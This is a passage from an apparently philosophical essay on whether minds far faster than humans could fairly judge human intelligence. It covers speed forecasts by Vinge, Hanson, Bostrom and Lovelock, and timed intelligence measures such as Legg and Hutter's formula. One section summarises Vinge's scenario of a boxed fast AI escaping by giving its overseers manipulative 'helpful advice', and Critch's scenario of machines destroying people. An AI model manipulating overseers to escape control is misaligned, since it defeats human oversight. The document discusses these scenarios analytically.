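Block objects to accounts of this type in his chapter. He considers the idea that a machine thinks if our best thinkers about thinking believe it does. He says this is false, though it sounds like a platitude, because even our best thinkers make mistakes. He accepts at most that their opinion would make it rational for the rest of us to believe that the machine thinks.

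A defender of response-dependence can answer that the opinion observers would reach under ideal conditions decides the matter, not the opinion of any actual panel. "Ideal" then has to mean more than "such that they get it right", or the definition tells us nothing. The definition also has to deal with Block's look-up machine, which would impress any observer who only talked to it for an hour. If ideal observers can look inside, they will probably dismiss the machine because of how it works, and the account becomes hard to distinguish from the one that uses humans as a sample. Pettit could accept this, since he thinks people's responses can direct them to a property that exists independently of those responses.

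### Can we do without the human example?

One good argument for defining intelligence by one's own kind is that humans are the only clear example of it people have. If someone drops every comparison with humans and defines intelligence as complex information processing, a rainstorm might qualify. If she defines it as keeping to a goal, a thermostat might. She can add conditions to exclude both, but she knows to exclude them only because they are so unlike people. Without that comparison, it is hard to say why a fast machine would be wrong to call thermostats intelligent and humans unintelligent.

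Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) supports a linguistic version of this argument. To interpret a stranger's sounds as speech, you have to work out what he means and what he believes at the same time. Davidson thinks you can do this only if you assume he is right about most things, by your own standards. If you can't translate any of the sounds, you lose your reason to think he was speaking. So nothing could convince you that you had met a being whose thoughts your language couldn't express at all.

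Davidson saw that it would be arbitrary to decree that all languages are translatable, so he supports the claim by arguing that we don't understand what it would be for sentences to be true in a language if we set translation aside. He also considers the objection that we might understand the Saturnians, who could understand the Plutonians, even though we could not understand the Plutonians ourselves. He replies that if a Saturnian seemed to tell us he was translating Plutonian, we would begin to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

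In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies with an example of people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk and manage their daily lives, but they can't understand general relativity. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to show that nothing true was beyond their understanding, and he would be wrong. Our own position may be similar. Davidson could answer that nine-year-olds and adults share many beliefs, so an adult mind isn't wholly unlike a child's. This seems fair, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that we may need some common ground with a mind to have evidence that it thinks. It doesn't show that a mind must have common ground with us to think at all.

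Even if Davidson is right, his argument favours the woman. The machine can record and translate her question, and they agree that Leeds and York are cities and that trains leave at set times. Davidson requires them to be alike in belief and reasoning, but he says nothing about pace. His argument would not support a machine that understood her question and still denied that she could think.

### Starting from people without requiring likeness

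Millière and Rathkopf object to turning the human starting point into a requirement. They borrow Boyle's term *investigative kinds* for abilities that only tell researchers what to look for first. Researchers look for something like human reasoning in a language model, find out how the model works, and revise their idea of reasoning accordingly. After enough rounds, they may end up with categories that suit machines better than people. Their paper, which first appeared in 2024 and was published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, identifies two mistakes that keep researchers from revising their ideas.

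*Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a machine's success because it used a method that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf think what matters is whether the method is general. A model that uses a strange but general procedure for addition can add, but one that has memorised a list of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum that isn't on the list. This gives Block an objection to the look-up machine that doesn't depend on comparing it with humans, which he lacked before. It doesn't completely settle his case, because the machine's list contains every conversation that fits into an hour, so the fault would show only after the hour was up.

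The other is *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else may have caused it. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

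A shortage of computation can hide an ability too. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. In one test sentence, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions, the model's answer for the blank was "jars". After more, it was "glow sticks". Since the model and the question were the same both times, Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the first answer didn't show an inability to solve the problem.

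A person who has one millisecond to plan a train journey is much like that model after too few steps. If a machine took her failure as proof that she couldn't plan journeys, it would commit auxiliary oversight. But a defender of the deadline-relative view could object that the time limit is part of the test. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is independent of the ability in question, so their distinction can't by itself show that speed is no part of intelligence. The machine could fairly keep the limit if it wanted to know whether she could plan a journey in a millisecond, but it would have to let her finish to find out whether she could plan one at all.

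## Forecasts of minds that run faster than ours, 1993–2026

Whether a fast machine would let the woman finish depends on its character and goals. Since 1993, several writers have predicted how fast minds would regard people, and most expect boredom, distance or indifference. Robin Hanson comes closest to predicting contempt, but his reasons concern money and rank more than intelligence.

### A dog's mind, run very fast

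Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicts in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He considers a proposal to lock up such a mind and use only its results, and asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner, confined to a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Ten years of planning for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

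Vinge doesn't say what the prisoner thinks of his masters, but to carry out the plan, the prisoner has to work out what they want, what they believe and which advice they will follow. He might despise them, as a swindler can despise his victims, but he has to treat them as thinkers.

Vinge uses *weak superhumanity* to mean a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster, and *strong superhumanity* to mean a better kind of mind. He thinks the difference is profound. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still have none.

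The example makes it plausible that speed can't replace quality of thought, and it shows that a fast judge needn't be a good one. But it doesn't show that speed never leads to better thinking. Unlike dogs, people can write things down and build on what others worked out, and a thousand years of human living has produced a lot of mathematics. A fast human mind might therefore end up knowing far more than a slow one, even if both began with the same abilities.

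### Speed as social class

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of *ems*, or whole brain emulations. Each em has the habits and style of the person whose brain it copies. Hanson, an economist, assumes that anyone can run an em faster by paying for more hardware, and that the cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, up to about a million times human speed. The typical working em runs at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000). Ems who often talk to each other prefer to run at the same speed, so speeds cluster around a few standard values, each about eight times the next lowest.

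Hanson expects these differences in speed to create social classes. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, he argues that the more an argument or negotiation matters, the more it helps to out-think the other side, so firms would give their leaders the fastest minds. He imagines a firm with one very fast boss, whose managers temporarily run at the boss's speed for meetings. If fast ems are richer, win arguments and hold the important jobs, others will look up to them, as people look up to the rich and powerful now. Slow ems may also seem half dead. If the em era lasts only two years, an em running at a millionth of human speed will experience about one minute of it.

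In Hanson's forecast, ordinary humans rank lower still. They can't earn wages, because ems do most jobs better, so they live off their assets at the edge of em society. Hanson predicts that ems will feel gratitude towards humans, "but not respect".

This is contempt for a social position. Hanson doesn't say that ems would think humans unable to reason, which would be an odd opinion for minds copied from human brains. He predicts that ems will show off with clever speech more than with fast speech, because speed is easy to buy. An em who inferred stupidity from slowness would be mistaking a lack of money for a lack of intelligence. Unlike a human, however, a slow em can disprove that inference by briefly renting faster hardware.

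Hanson's forecast also depends on emulations arriving while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities. That now looks unlikely, since language models can do a lot of human work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Machines that had never been human would have less reason for gratitude, and they might also lack the ems' reason for knowing that slow people think.

### Friends, gardens and rocks

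In the passage that Milan quotes from Bostrom, a fast emulated mind sees a friend drop a teacup. While the cup falls and the friend's body slowly takes on the look of a "frozen oops", the emulation has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. It knows that alarm is spreading through the friend's brain, so it doesn't mistake his stillness for a lack of thought.

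Bostrom mainly forecasts that fast minds would be distant from ours. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that a fast mind could partly cope with the slowness of the world by being very small or by living in a virtual world. It would then spend most of its time among things that happen at its own speed. He calls a fast emulation of a human mind a *speed superintelligence* because it does only what a human does, but faster.

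James Lovelock, known for the Gaia hypothesis, predicts in *Novacene* (2019) that future electronic beings will think 10,000 times faster than people and regard us as we now regard plants. He calls these beings cyborgs. A passage in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* puts the theoretical limit at a million times human speed but calls that improbable in practice. It suggests watching your garden grow to get an idea of how we would look to the cyborgs.

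In the same passage, Lovelock says that cyborgs would find long-distance travel extremely boring, because a flight to Australia would last about 3,000 years for them. A day's journey would last about that long at k = 1,000,000, but only about 27 years at his own figure of 10,000.

*Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract in Nautilus by James Lovelock, describes people as the cyborgs would see them, "locked in an extraordinarily slow process of perception and action". Lovelock found it almost impossible to imagine negotiations between the two species, but he didn't expect cyborgs to hate people. When an interviewer asked him in BBC Science Focus (*James Lovelock*) whether cyborgs would look at us like plants, he said yes, and added that plants are desirable and that people like them.

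In Lovelock's forecast, cyborgs may be fond of humans but would still have a low view of our intelligence. His grounds for this are weak. He told Discover that we think 10,000 times faster than plants, and concluded that we would stand to cyborgs much as plants stand to us. But a speed ratio compares minds that do the same mental work, and it isn't clear what mental work plants and people share. People think plants unintelligent mainly because of what they don't do at any speed. If you film a bean plant for a month and play the film 10,000 times faster, you see it circle and climb but never speak, whereas a cyborg that did the same with a film of people would hear them talk.

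Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has compared humans to plants and rocks to explain why fast machines could be dangerous. He tells people that transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells fire, so we might look like stationary objects to future machines. He also shows some of them a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, in which almost nobody seems to move. He said the film was slowed about a hundred times, though one reader calculated from the frame rates that it was closer to 26. Critch had tried the comparison on about thirty people and shown half of them the film. He reported that they all became more thoughtful, and that those who saw the film spent longer thinking about how things could go wrong.

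That was an informal trial of a way to persuade people, and it couldn't show how machines would judge anyone. In Critch's scenario, machines might take people apart for their carbon atoms without ever forming an opinion of human minds. He reasons from how little regard people show for plants and insects. But people who watch the film don't conclude that the passengers are stupid, because they know they are seeing people in slow motion. A machine that knew as much about people could also avoid that mistake, but it might still take them apart for their carbon.

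### When a whole society speeds up

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software people living in a software world. If engineers outside gave the system a thousand times more computing power and used it to speed up everything equally, the inhabitants would think a thousand times faster. Their clocks and everything else around them would speed up by the same factor, so no measurement inside their world could reveal the change. An egg would still take four minutes to boil by their clocks, and a student who had failed algebra would still fail it.

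The insiders could discover the speedup only by looking out at the physical world, which would seem to have slowed down. Hutter says the people out there would appear "slower (but not dumber)". He doesn't argue at length for the words in brackets, but they follow from the case. Changing the computer did nothing to the people outside, so if they were intelligent before, they still are. The insiders haven't become better at anything either, except as measured by the outside clock.

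Hutter then changes the speed of one side at a time. If the engineers speed up the machine but not the woman, it has more than four days of its own time to think between two of her words. It learns nothing new from her in that time, so by its own clock its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. If they speed up the surroundings instead, the effect on the machine is the same as slowing it down. It then has more information for each decision and less time to think about it. Hutter says this doesn't necessarily make it dumber, provided it still has enough computing power to process what arrives.

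Whether speed looks like intelligence depends on which clock the judge uses. A faster agent makes more intelligent decisions as measured by a clock in its surroundings, because it can think more before each event. Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

Extra speed stops helping once a player has nothing left to improve. Hutter's example is noughts and crosses, in which a perfect strategy exists and nobody can play more intelligently than that, however fast they are. In harder games the method matters too. A University of Notre Dame lecture describes a match of 100 games between two chess programs. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. (How much a constant speed-up adds on a formal measure of intelligence depends on the measure.)

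Hutter also thinks slow observers could misjudge fast minds. People could record the software society and study it in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recorders would be too slow. The recordings might look meaningless, because perfectly compressed information can't be told apart from random noise. He suspects that outsiders would end up seeing an interesting physical process rather than a society. Their mistake would resemble that of von Baer's forty-minute man, who saw the living world as lifeless because it was too slow for him.

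### Would a careful judge be misled?

A fast machine could test whether people can think by listening to recordings of them at its own pace. The woman's question would take six seconds of the machine's time, or six millionths of a second on the wall clock. Recordings are much easier for the fast side to use. A person would need 114 years to hear one wall-clock hour of the machine's conversation at an ordinary pace, so a human listener could never catch up. The machine could get through an hour of human conversation in 3.6 milliseconds.

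Writing shows even less about how fast its author thought. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The proof doesn't show whether Euclid, or whoever found it, took an afternoon or ten years. A machine that could follow it would learn that a member of a slow species had reasoned correctly about an infinite collection. One good proof is weak evidence of what most people can do, so a fair judge would also read ordinary letters, recipes and complaints to the council.

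Today's language models already interact with people in roughly this way. If a woman spends ten minutes typing a message, the model receives the same tokens as if she had pasted it in at once, unless the software adds timestamps. The model does no work on the conversation between her messages, so it doesn't have to wait for her. The kind of boredom Lovelock describes would require a mind that keeps running while nothing happens.

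However, a fast machine may not bother to listen to people, just as very few people watch time-lapse films of their gardens every evening, though they could. It could speed up a recording, but an hour of human talk would still take an hour of its own time. It would also have livelier company in other fast machines. If there were one fast machine for every person, and both talked equally often by their own clocks, people would produce about one millionth of the conversation.

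I think this reply is right about what a machine might do, but it doesn't justify a low opinion of human intelligence. A machine that hasn't listened to people has no grounds for judging their intelligence, and hearing one question takes only six seconds. Some machines would also have strong reasons to listen. Vinge's prisoner can't escape without studying his masters, and a machine that depends on people for electricity has reason to find out what they are planning.

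Hanson adds an economic reason in *Fast Em Bosses*. Ems who often talk to humans would run at nearly human speed, because running faster is awkward and wasteful. A fast machine could likewise slow itself down for a telephone call. The machines that dealt with people most would then be the least likely to find them slow. The fastest machines might know people only by reputation, and any low opinion they had of people might rest on that.

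### How fast people and machines are now

All these forecasts assume speed ratios in the thousands or more. Current language models produce text faster than people do, but by a smaller factor. In early 2024 a typical model produced about 50 tokens a second. In February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that ran on special hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second. The table converts these speeds by assuming that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word and that a word carries five bits, the figure from Zheng and Meister.

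| | Words per second | Bits per second | Compared with a talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typist | 2 | 10 | 0.75 times |
| An English talk | 2.7 | 13 | 1 |
| A model at 50 tokens a second | 38 | 190 | 14 times |
| A model at 1,000 tokens a second | 750 | 3,750 | 280 times |
| A speaker at k = 1,000,000 | 2.7 million | 13 million | 1,000,000 times |

Even the model at 1,000 tokens a second would have to become about 3,500 times faster to match the last row. A model that produces text quickly can still take a long time to think, because many current models write long private notes before they answer a hard question. If the notes run to 10,000 tokens, the model in the third row needs more than three minutes, and a person who knows the answer will be faster.

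The human figures have a similar limitation. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. When a typist presses a different key, that counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between letters doesn't count. The senses take in far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, which notes that many people will object to the low figure, goes through the calculation for the eye. One light-sensitive cone cell passes on about 270 bits a second, and six million of them pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second.

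Neither number measures how fast a person thinks. A chess player who studies a position for five minutes and then chooses one of thirty possible moves has expressed about five bits, or one bit a minute, even though she may have done the best thinking of her life. A fast machine that measured her mind by her output would conclude that she thinks far more slowly at a chessboard than at a keyboard.

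In Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Zheng and Meister say that our ancestors chose an ecological niche "where the world is slow enough to make survival possible", and that people need their full rate of 10 bits a second only in the worst situations. Someone who judges intelligence by whether a creature can respond in time to its own surroundings should find this rate good enough, at least until machines start to determine how quickly people must respond.

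The figures of a million or more come mostly from comparing electronic hardware with neurons. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimates that electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Critch's figure of ten million is the same kind of comparison. Like clock rates, these figures don't account for how many steps a thought takes.

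The ratio k also depends heavily on the task. An ordinary processor multiplies two ten-digit numbers in about a billionth of a second. A person with a pencil may need two minutes, about a hundred billion times as long. But the same processor might take longer than a person to describe a photograph.

A machine that copied the brain's way of working would struggle to reach a million-fold speed-up (k = 1,000,000). Hutter cites estimates that a brain does 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Even at the lower figure, the machine would need roughly 10^21 operations a second, or about a million chips like the H100. The chips would also have to keep in step. A signal takes very roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain, so it would have to cross the machine in about ten billionths of a second, and light travels only three metres in that time. Engineers would therefore have to fit a million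 chips into a small room and keep them from overheating, which nobody can do with present hardware.

At k = 1,000, the same calculation gives a thousand chips within three kilometres of each other, which is ordinary engineering. This makes Hanson's typical ratio of 1,000 easier to take seriously, though a million may still be possible, since a different method of thinking might need fewer steps than the brain does. Hanson calculates that ems running 1,000 times faster than humans could chat normally only within about 15 kilometres of each other, a distance that would shrink to 15 metres at a million.

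### Would a low verdict matter?

People may worry about a fast machine's opinion of them mostly because of how it might then treat them. But a mind's speed can matter morally apart from any judgement of its intelligence. In a 2014 chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a principle about the *subjective rate of time*, or how fast time passes for the one experiencing it. They propose that where the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, it should be measured in subjective time. Suppose a court sentences a machine at k = 1,000,000 to two years in prison. The machine would experience two million years if the prison measured the sentence by the wall clock, but would be released after 63 seconds on that clock if the prison used the machine's own time.

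On this principle, an hour of pain for the woman counts as one hour, while the same hour for the machine, if it can suffer, counts as 114 years. A doctor with one dose of painkiller for the two of them would have a strong reason to treat the machine first, because the woman would experience less pain while she waited. Her intelligence is irrelevant to this choice, and each hour of pain she experiences still matters as much as each hour the machine experiences.

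Animals may already be a mild version of this case. For the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Jason Schukraft compared species on 13 measures related to reaction times, nerves and the senses. He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in how they experience time in ways that matter morally. He also estimated that the fastest species has at most a hundred times as many moments of experience per second as the slowest, with humans near the middle. Songbirds and honeybees may have two to ten times as many as people do, so a pain that lasts one second might feel longer to them.

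These figures are uncertain, because nobody can measure an animal's experience directly and quick vision doesn't prove that an animal thinks quickly. But if they are even roughly right, some animals already experience time faster than people do. Few people think this makes a bee more intelligent than a person, and being faster gives a bee no special authority to judge us.

Schukraft argues that length of experience matters under each of the main theories of welfare, which measure it by pleasure and pain, by satisfied desires, or by a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Under these theories, a pain doesn't count less because the sufferer is bad at reasoning. Some views of moral status do give weight to reason or self-awareness, and under those views a judgment that slow minds are unintelligent could matter, but only if it were about the quality of their thought rather than its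 speed. A person who takes a week to reach a decision can reason and choose as well as one who takes a second.

Good treatment doesn't always depend on respect. Hanson suggests that humans in his em world might become like today's retired people, whom others "rarely kill or steal from" even though they no longer earn wages. In Critch's scenario, machines destroy people without judging them. Our safety may therefore depend more on what fast machines want, and whether anyone can hold them to rules, than on what they think of our minds.

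Vinge recalls the mathematician I. J. Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He calls it a wonderful idea but says most of his friends don't believe in it, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. A fast machine might gain something if it expected a still faster one to arrive, but only if the faster machine cared how the first had behaved.

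## Definitions and tests of intelligence that deal with time

A fast machine testing human intelligence would have to decide whether to time the test. Psychologists have faced the same decision for about a century.

### Speed tests and power tests

A pure *speed test* has questions so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and the score is the number a person finishes before time runs out. One example is crossing out as many "e"s on a page as possible in two minutes. A pure *power test* has questions that get steadily harder and no time limit, so the score reflects the hardest questions a person can answer. In 1937 the psychologist Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability as the level of difficulty at which they would have an even chance of success if they had infinite time. On his definition, speeding someone up would not change their ability, because the definition already gives them unlimited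 time.

Most intelligence tests mix speed and power. The 2008 edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale builds its overall score from ten subtests. Two are two-minute speed tests, one of which involves copying the symbols that go with a row of digits, and some of the others have time limits. A slow person who never makes a mistake therefore loses points, and the overall score alone doesn't show how many points she lost by being slow.

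People who react quickly tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. In a typical experiment, a light comes on and the subject presses a button as soon as possible. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence scores and the time people take over simple tasks. A correlation of zero would mean no relation, and −1 would mean that the score could be worked out exactly from the time. The correlation they found accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) tested 900 Scots in their fifties and found stronger correlations of −0.31 when there was one button to press and −0.49 when the subjects had to choose among four.

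We can infer little from these figures about a mind at k = 1,000,000. If everyone became a million times faster, every reaction time would shrink by the same factor and the correlation would still be −0.24.

Extending the trend line beyond the human range doesn't work either. Suppose, in round figures, that people take 0.7 seconds on average to choose among four buttons, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A machine that took no time at all would be seven standard deviations faster than average. With a correlation of −0.49, the line predicts a score 3.4 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 151. The prediction is practically the same for a machine a thousand times faster than a person, a machine a million times faster, and a simple device like a doorbell that responds almost instantly.

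On hard problems, the relation between speed and intelligence can reverse. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) reports that, among 650 participants in a large brain-scanning project, those with higher intelligence scores took more time over difficult problems. Computer models of the participants' brains suggest that this is related to how synchronised activity is across the brain. The models' decision circuits took in more of the evidence before settling on an answer when activity in different parts of the brain was more synchronised, and decided too early when it was less so.

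Another reason may be that people who can't see how to solve a puzzle guess and move on. Either way, a judge who considered only speed would sometimes prefer the worse thinker. The careful solvers presumably do better because they think more, not because they are slow, and a fast machine could do as much thinking in far less time.

### A definition that counts turns

Psychologists made their tests for humans and checked them on humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any agent whatever. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

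Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule that takes the same history and gives the agent's next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward can never exceed 1.
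- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A simple environment has a small K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ is the sum, the agent's *universal intelligence*.

If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment adds 0.1 to its score, but the same reward in the complex one would add less than 0.001. So the formula gives a low score to the chess computer Deep Blue, which plays one complicated game superbly and can't do anything else.

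One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. On each turn the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

The agent and the environment take turns, and V adds up rewards over turns, regardless of how long each turn takes. A player who takes a microsecond over each guess and a player who takes a year will get the same score if they make the same guesses, because the game does not continue until the player guesses. Speeding up the machine by a factor of a million, or slowing it to the speed of Suber's pails of pennies, leaves Υ unchanged.

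This holds only if the faster machine does the same thinking in each turn. If it instead used its extra speed to think through more steps before acting, it could choose better actions and score higher. But a slow copy allowed as many steps would earn the same score, so the improvement would come from the extra thinking, not the speed itself.

The definition does reward an agent for learning from few turns. A player who needs a thousand tosses to notice that the coins are biased will lose rewards that a player who notices sooner collects. Legg and Hutter call this being "data efficient" and distinguish it from the efficient use of time or computing power.

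Legg and Hutter also tried not to build a time scale for planning into their definition. Researchers commonly multiply each reward by a number such as 0.95 for every turn that passes before it arrives, which makes an agent plan about 20 turns ahead. But no single horizon suits every task. Five turns is long enough for noughts and crosses but too short for chess. Legg and Hutter instead cap the total reward, so each environment determines how much early rewards matter compared with late ones.

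Some definitions include time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter think that adding such limits to a definition is superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway. They think it is wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they had so many resources. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

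The rat example works well for brain size but less well for time. If one student solves a problem in a minute and another takes a day, many people will call the quick one cleverer. Legg and Hutter could answer that speed is evidence of ability, because the quick student can probably solve harder problems too. That would explain why people judge this way without making speed part of intelligence, and it fits the modest correlations between speed and ability among humans.

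Legg and Hutter claim that their definition is "in no way anthropocentric", but concede that it depends on the choice of reference machine. An environment with a short description on one computer may have a longer one on another, so a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. A fast machine could raise its own score by picking a reference machine on which the environments it does well in are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves and to the principle Legg and Hutter base them on, Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

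People might not score very well on this measure. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain processes information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs would score higher. So a fast machine could use the formula to argue that people are less intelligent than they think, but not because they are slow.

### A test that starts at a microsecond

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness therefore developed ways to estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe thought a practical test would need bigger changes, and one of their complaints was about time.

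Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, ask how a very slow agent can count as equal in intelligence to a very quick one that gets the same results. They admit that speed and intelligence may be different things, but argue that if time doesn't matter at all, intelligence becomes too easy to build, because a program that blindly tried every possibility would qualify. They also consider an agent more adaptable if it can produce a reasonable action quickly and improve it given more time.

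A time limit of a few seconds, the obvious remedy, would suit only humans, and agents could exploit it. An agent scored on total reward could earn a huge score by acting very fast and doing slightly better than chance. If the score is instead the average reward per action, an agent can act at random until it happens to be ahead and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this second strategy by discounting actions when the agent falls idle. If it makes ten moves in the first second of a ten-second session and then stops, only the first move counts.

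Their *anytime test* finds the subject's pace by trying longer and longer sessions:

1. Set the session length to one microsecond and the complexity to the lowest level.
2. Choose an environment of about that complexity that the subject hasn't met before. The designers balance the environments so that random play earns zero on average.
3. Let the subject play until the session ends, and record its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1.
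4. Raise the complexity if the reward was positive and lower it if the reward was negative. A perfect reward raises it by half.
5. Make the next session half as long again, and return to step 2.
6. When someone stops the test, average the rewards from all the sessions.

A person who needs a second to act cannot act in the first 35 sessions, but these take only about three seconds in total. After that, the sessions are long enough for her to act, and the complexity starts to adjust to her ability.

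But the early sessions still count, and she scores zero in each. Suppose she and a machine at k = 1,000,000 would both average 0.5 in every session that gives them time to act.

| Length of test | Completed sessions | Sessions long enough for the person | Person's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 46 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 52 | 17 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 74 | 39 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

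Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less the longer the test goes on, but the sessions lengthen so quickly that a year-long test has only 22 more of them than an hour-long one. After a year, the person would still have little more than half the score of a machine that plays no better than she does. Leaving out the sessions in which the subject had no time to act would easily fix this.

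The two authors also describe a version that ignores speed. It limits each session by the number of actions instead of microseconds, so the subject gets one action in the first session, then 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on. This change alone would turn the machine's win into a tie, with both scoring 0.5, although testing the person would take much longer.

Tests of this family had problems that had little to do with speed. An early one, the C-test, asked people to continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A formula set the difficulty of each series. People's results agreed well with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But Pritika Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a program of under a thousand lines that got respectable scores on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) answered a psychologist who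 had challenged AI researchers to try their systems on such tests.

A project called anYnt set out to build the anytime test. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, with Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others, gave a simplified version to a small group of people and to a program that used Q-learning, a basic learning method that records which actions have led to rewards in which situations. The people and the program scored about the same.

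The researchers questioned the test, including its way of choosing environments, rather than conclude that people are no more intelligent than Q-learning. Short random programs generate small worlds that give people little chance to use what they know about objects, language or each other. Questioning the test was surely better, but it shows how hard it is to do without the human example. The researchers' definition didn't mention humans, but they still relied on the human example to see that the test had missed something.

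### How quickly the work grows

An agent that blindly tries everything is a problem for any definition that ignores time. One way to exclude it without setting a time limit is to look at how the work grows as problems get bigger. Computer scientists who study *computational complexity* classify problems this way, usually ignoring constant factors such as k. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that efficiency in this sense matters to philosophy, including the dispute over whether computers can think.

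Suppose a lock has a row of switches, each up or down, and only one setting of the row opens it. The only method is to try every setting, and each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A person who tries one a second can get through all the settings of 12 switches in 68 minutes. A machine that tries a million a second can get through all the settings of 32 switches in 72 minutes, so being a million times faster lets it handle only 20 more switches in about the same time.

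Suppose someone has to compare every guest at a party with every other guest to find out which ones share a birthday. A person making one comparison a second can check a party of 85 guests in an hour, while the machine can check a party of about 85,000 in the same time.

| How the work grows with size n | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As n | 1,000 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |
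| As n² | 32 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
| As n³ | 10 times the size | 100 times the size |
| As 2ⁿ | 10 added to the size | 20 added to the size |

A slow thinker with a good method can beat a fast machine with a poor one. For example, a person might have learned to solve a problem of size n in n² steps, taking one step a second, while a machine has only a method that needs 2ⁿ steps but takes a million steps a second. The machine is faster on small problems, but the person catches up at a size of about 30. At a size of 50, the person needs 42 minutes and the machine needs 36 years.

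If intelligence consists in having methods whose work doesn't explode as problems get larger, making a mind faster or slower doesn't change how intelligent it is, because the work still grows in the same way. A person who uses the n² method has the better method at any value of k, and a fast machine could see this from how her times increased from one problem to the next, however long the first one took.

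This seems to capture much of what people admire in a clever solution, but it can't be all there is to intelligence. Growth rates describe what happens as problems get larger without limit, and real minds only meet problems of limited size. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient by the usual definition, which allows any fixed power of n, but nobody could use it even for n = 3. The constant factor also matters for many ordinary purposes, which is why someone who has to check 85,000 guests by tonight should hire the machine.

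### Postponing the explosion or avoiding it

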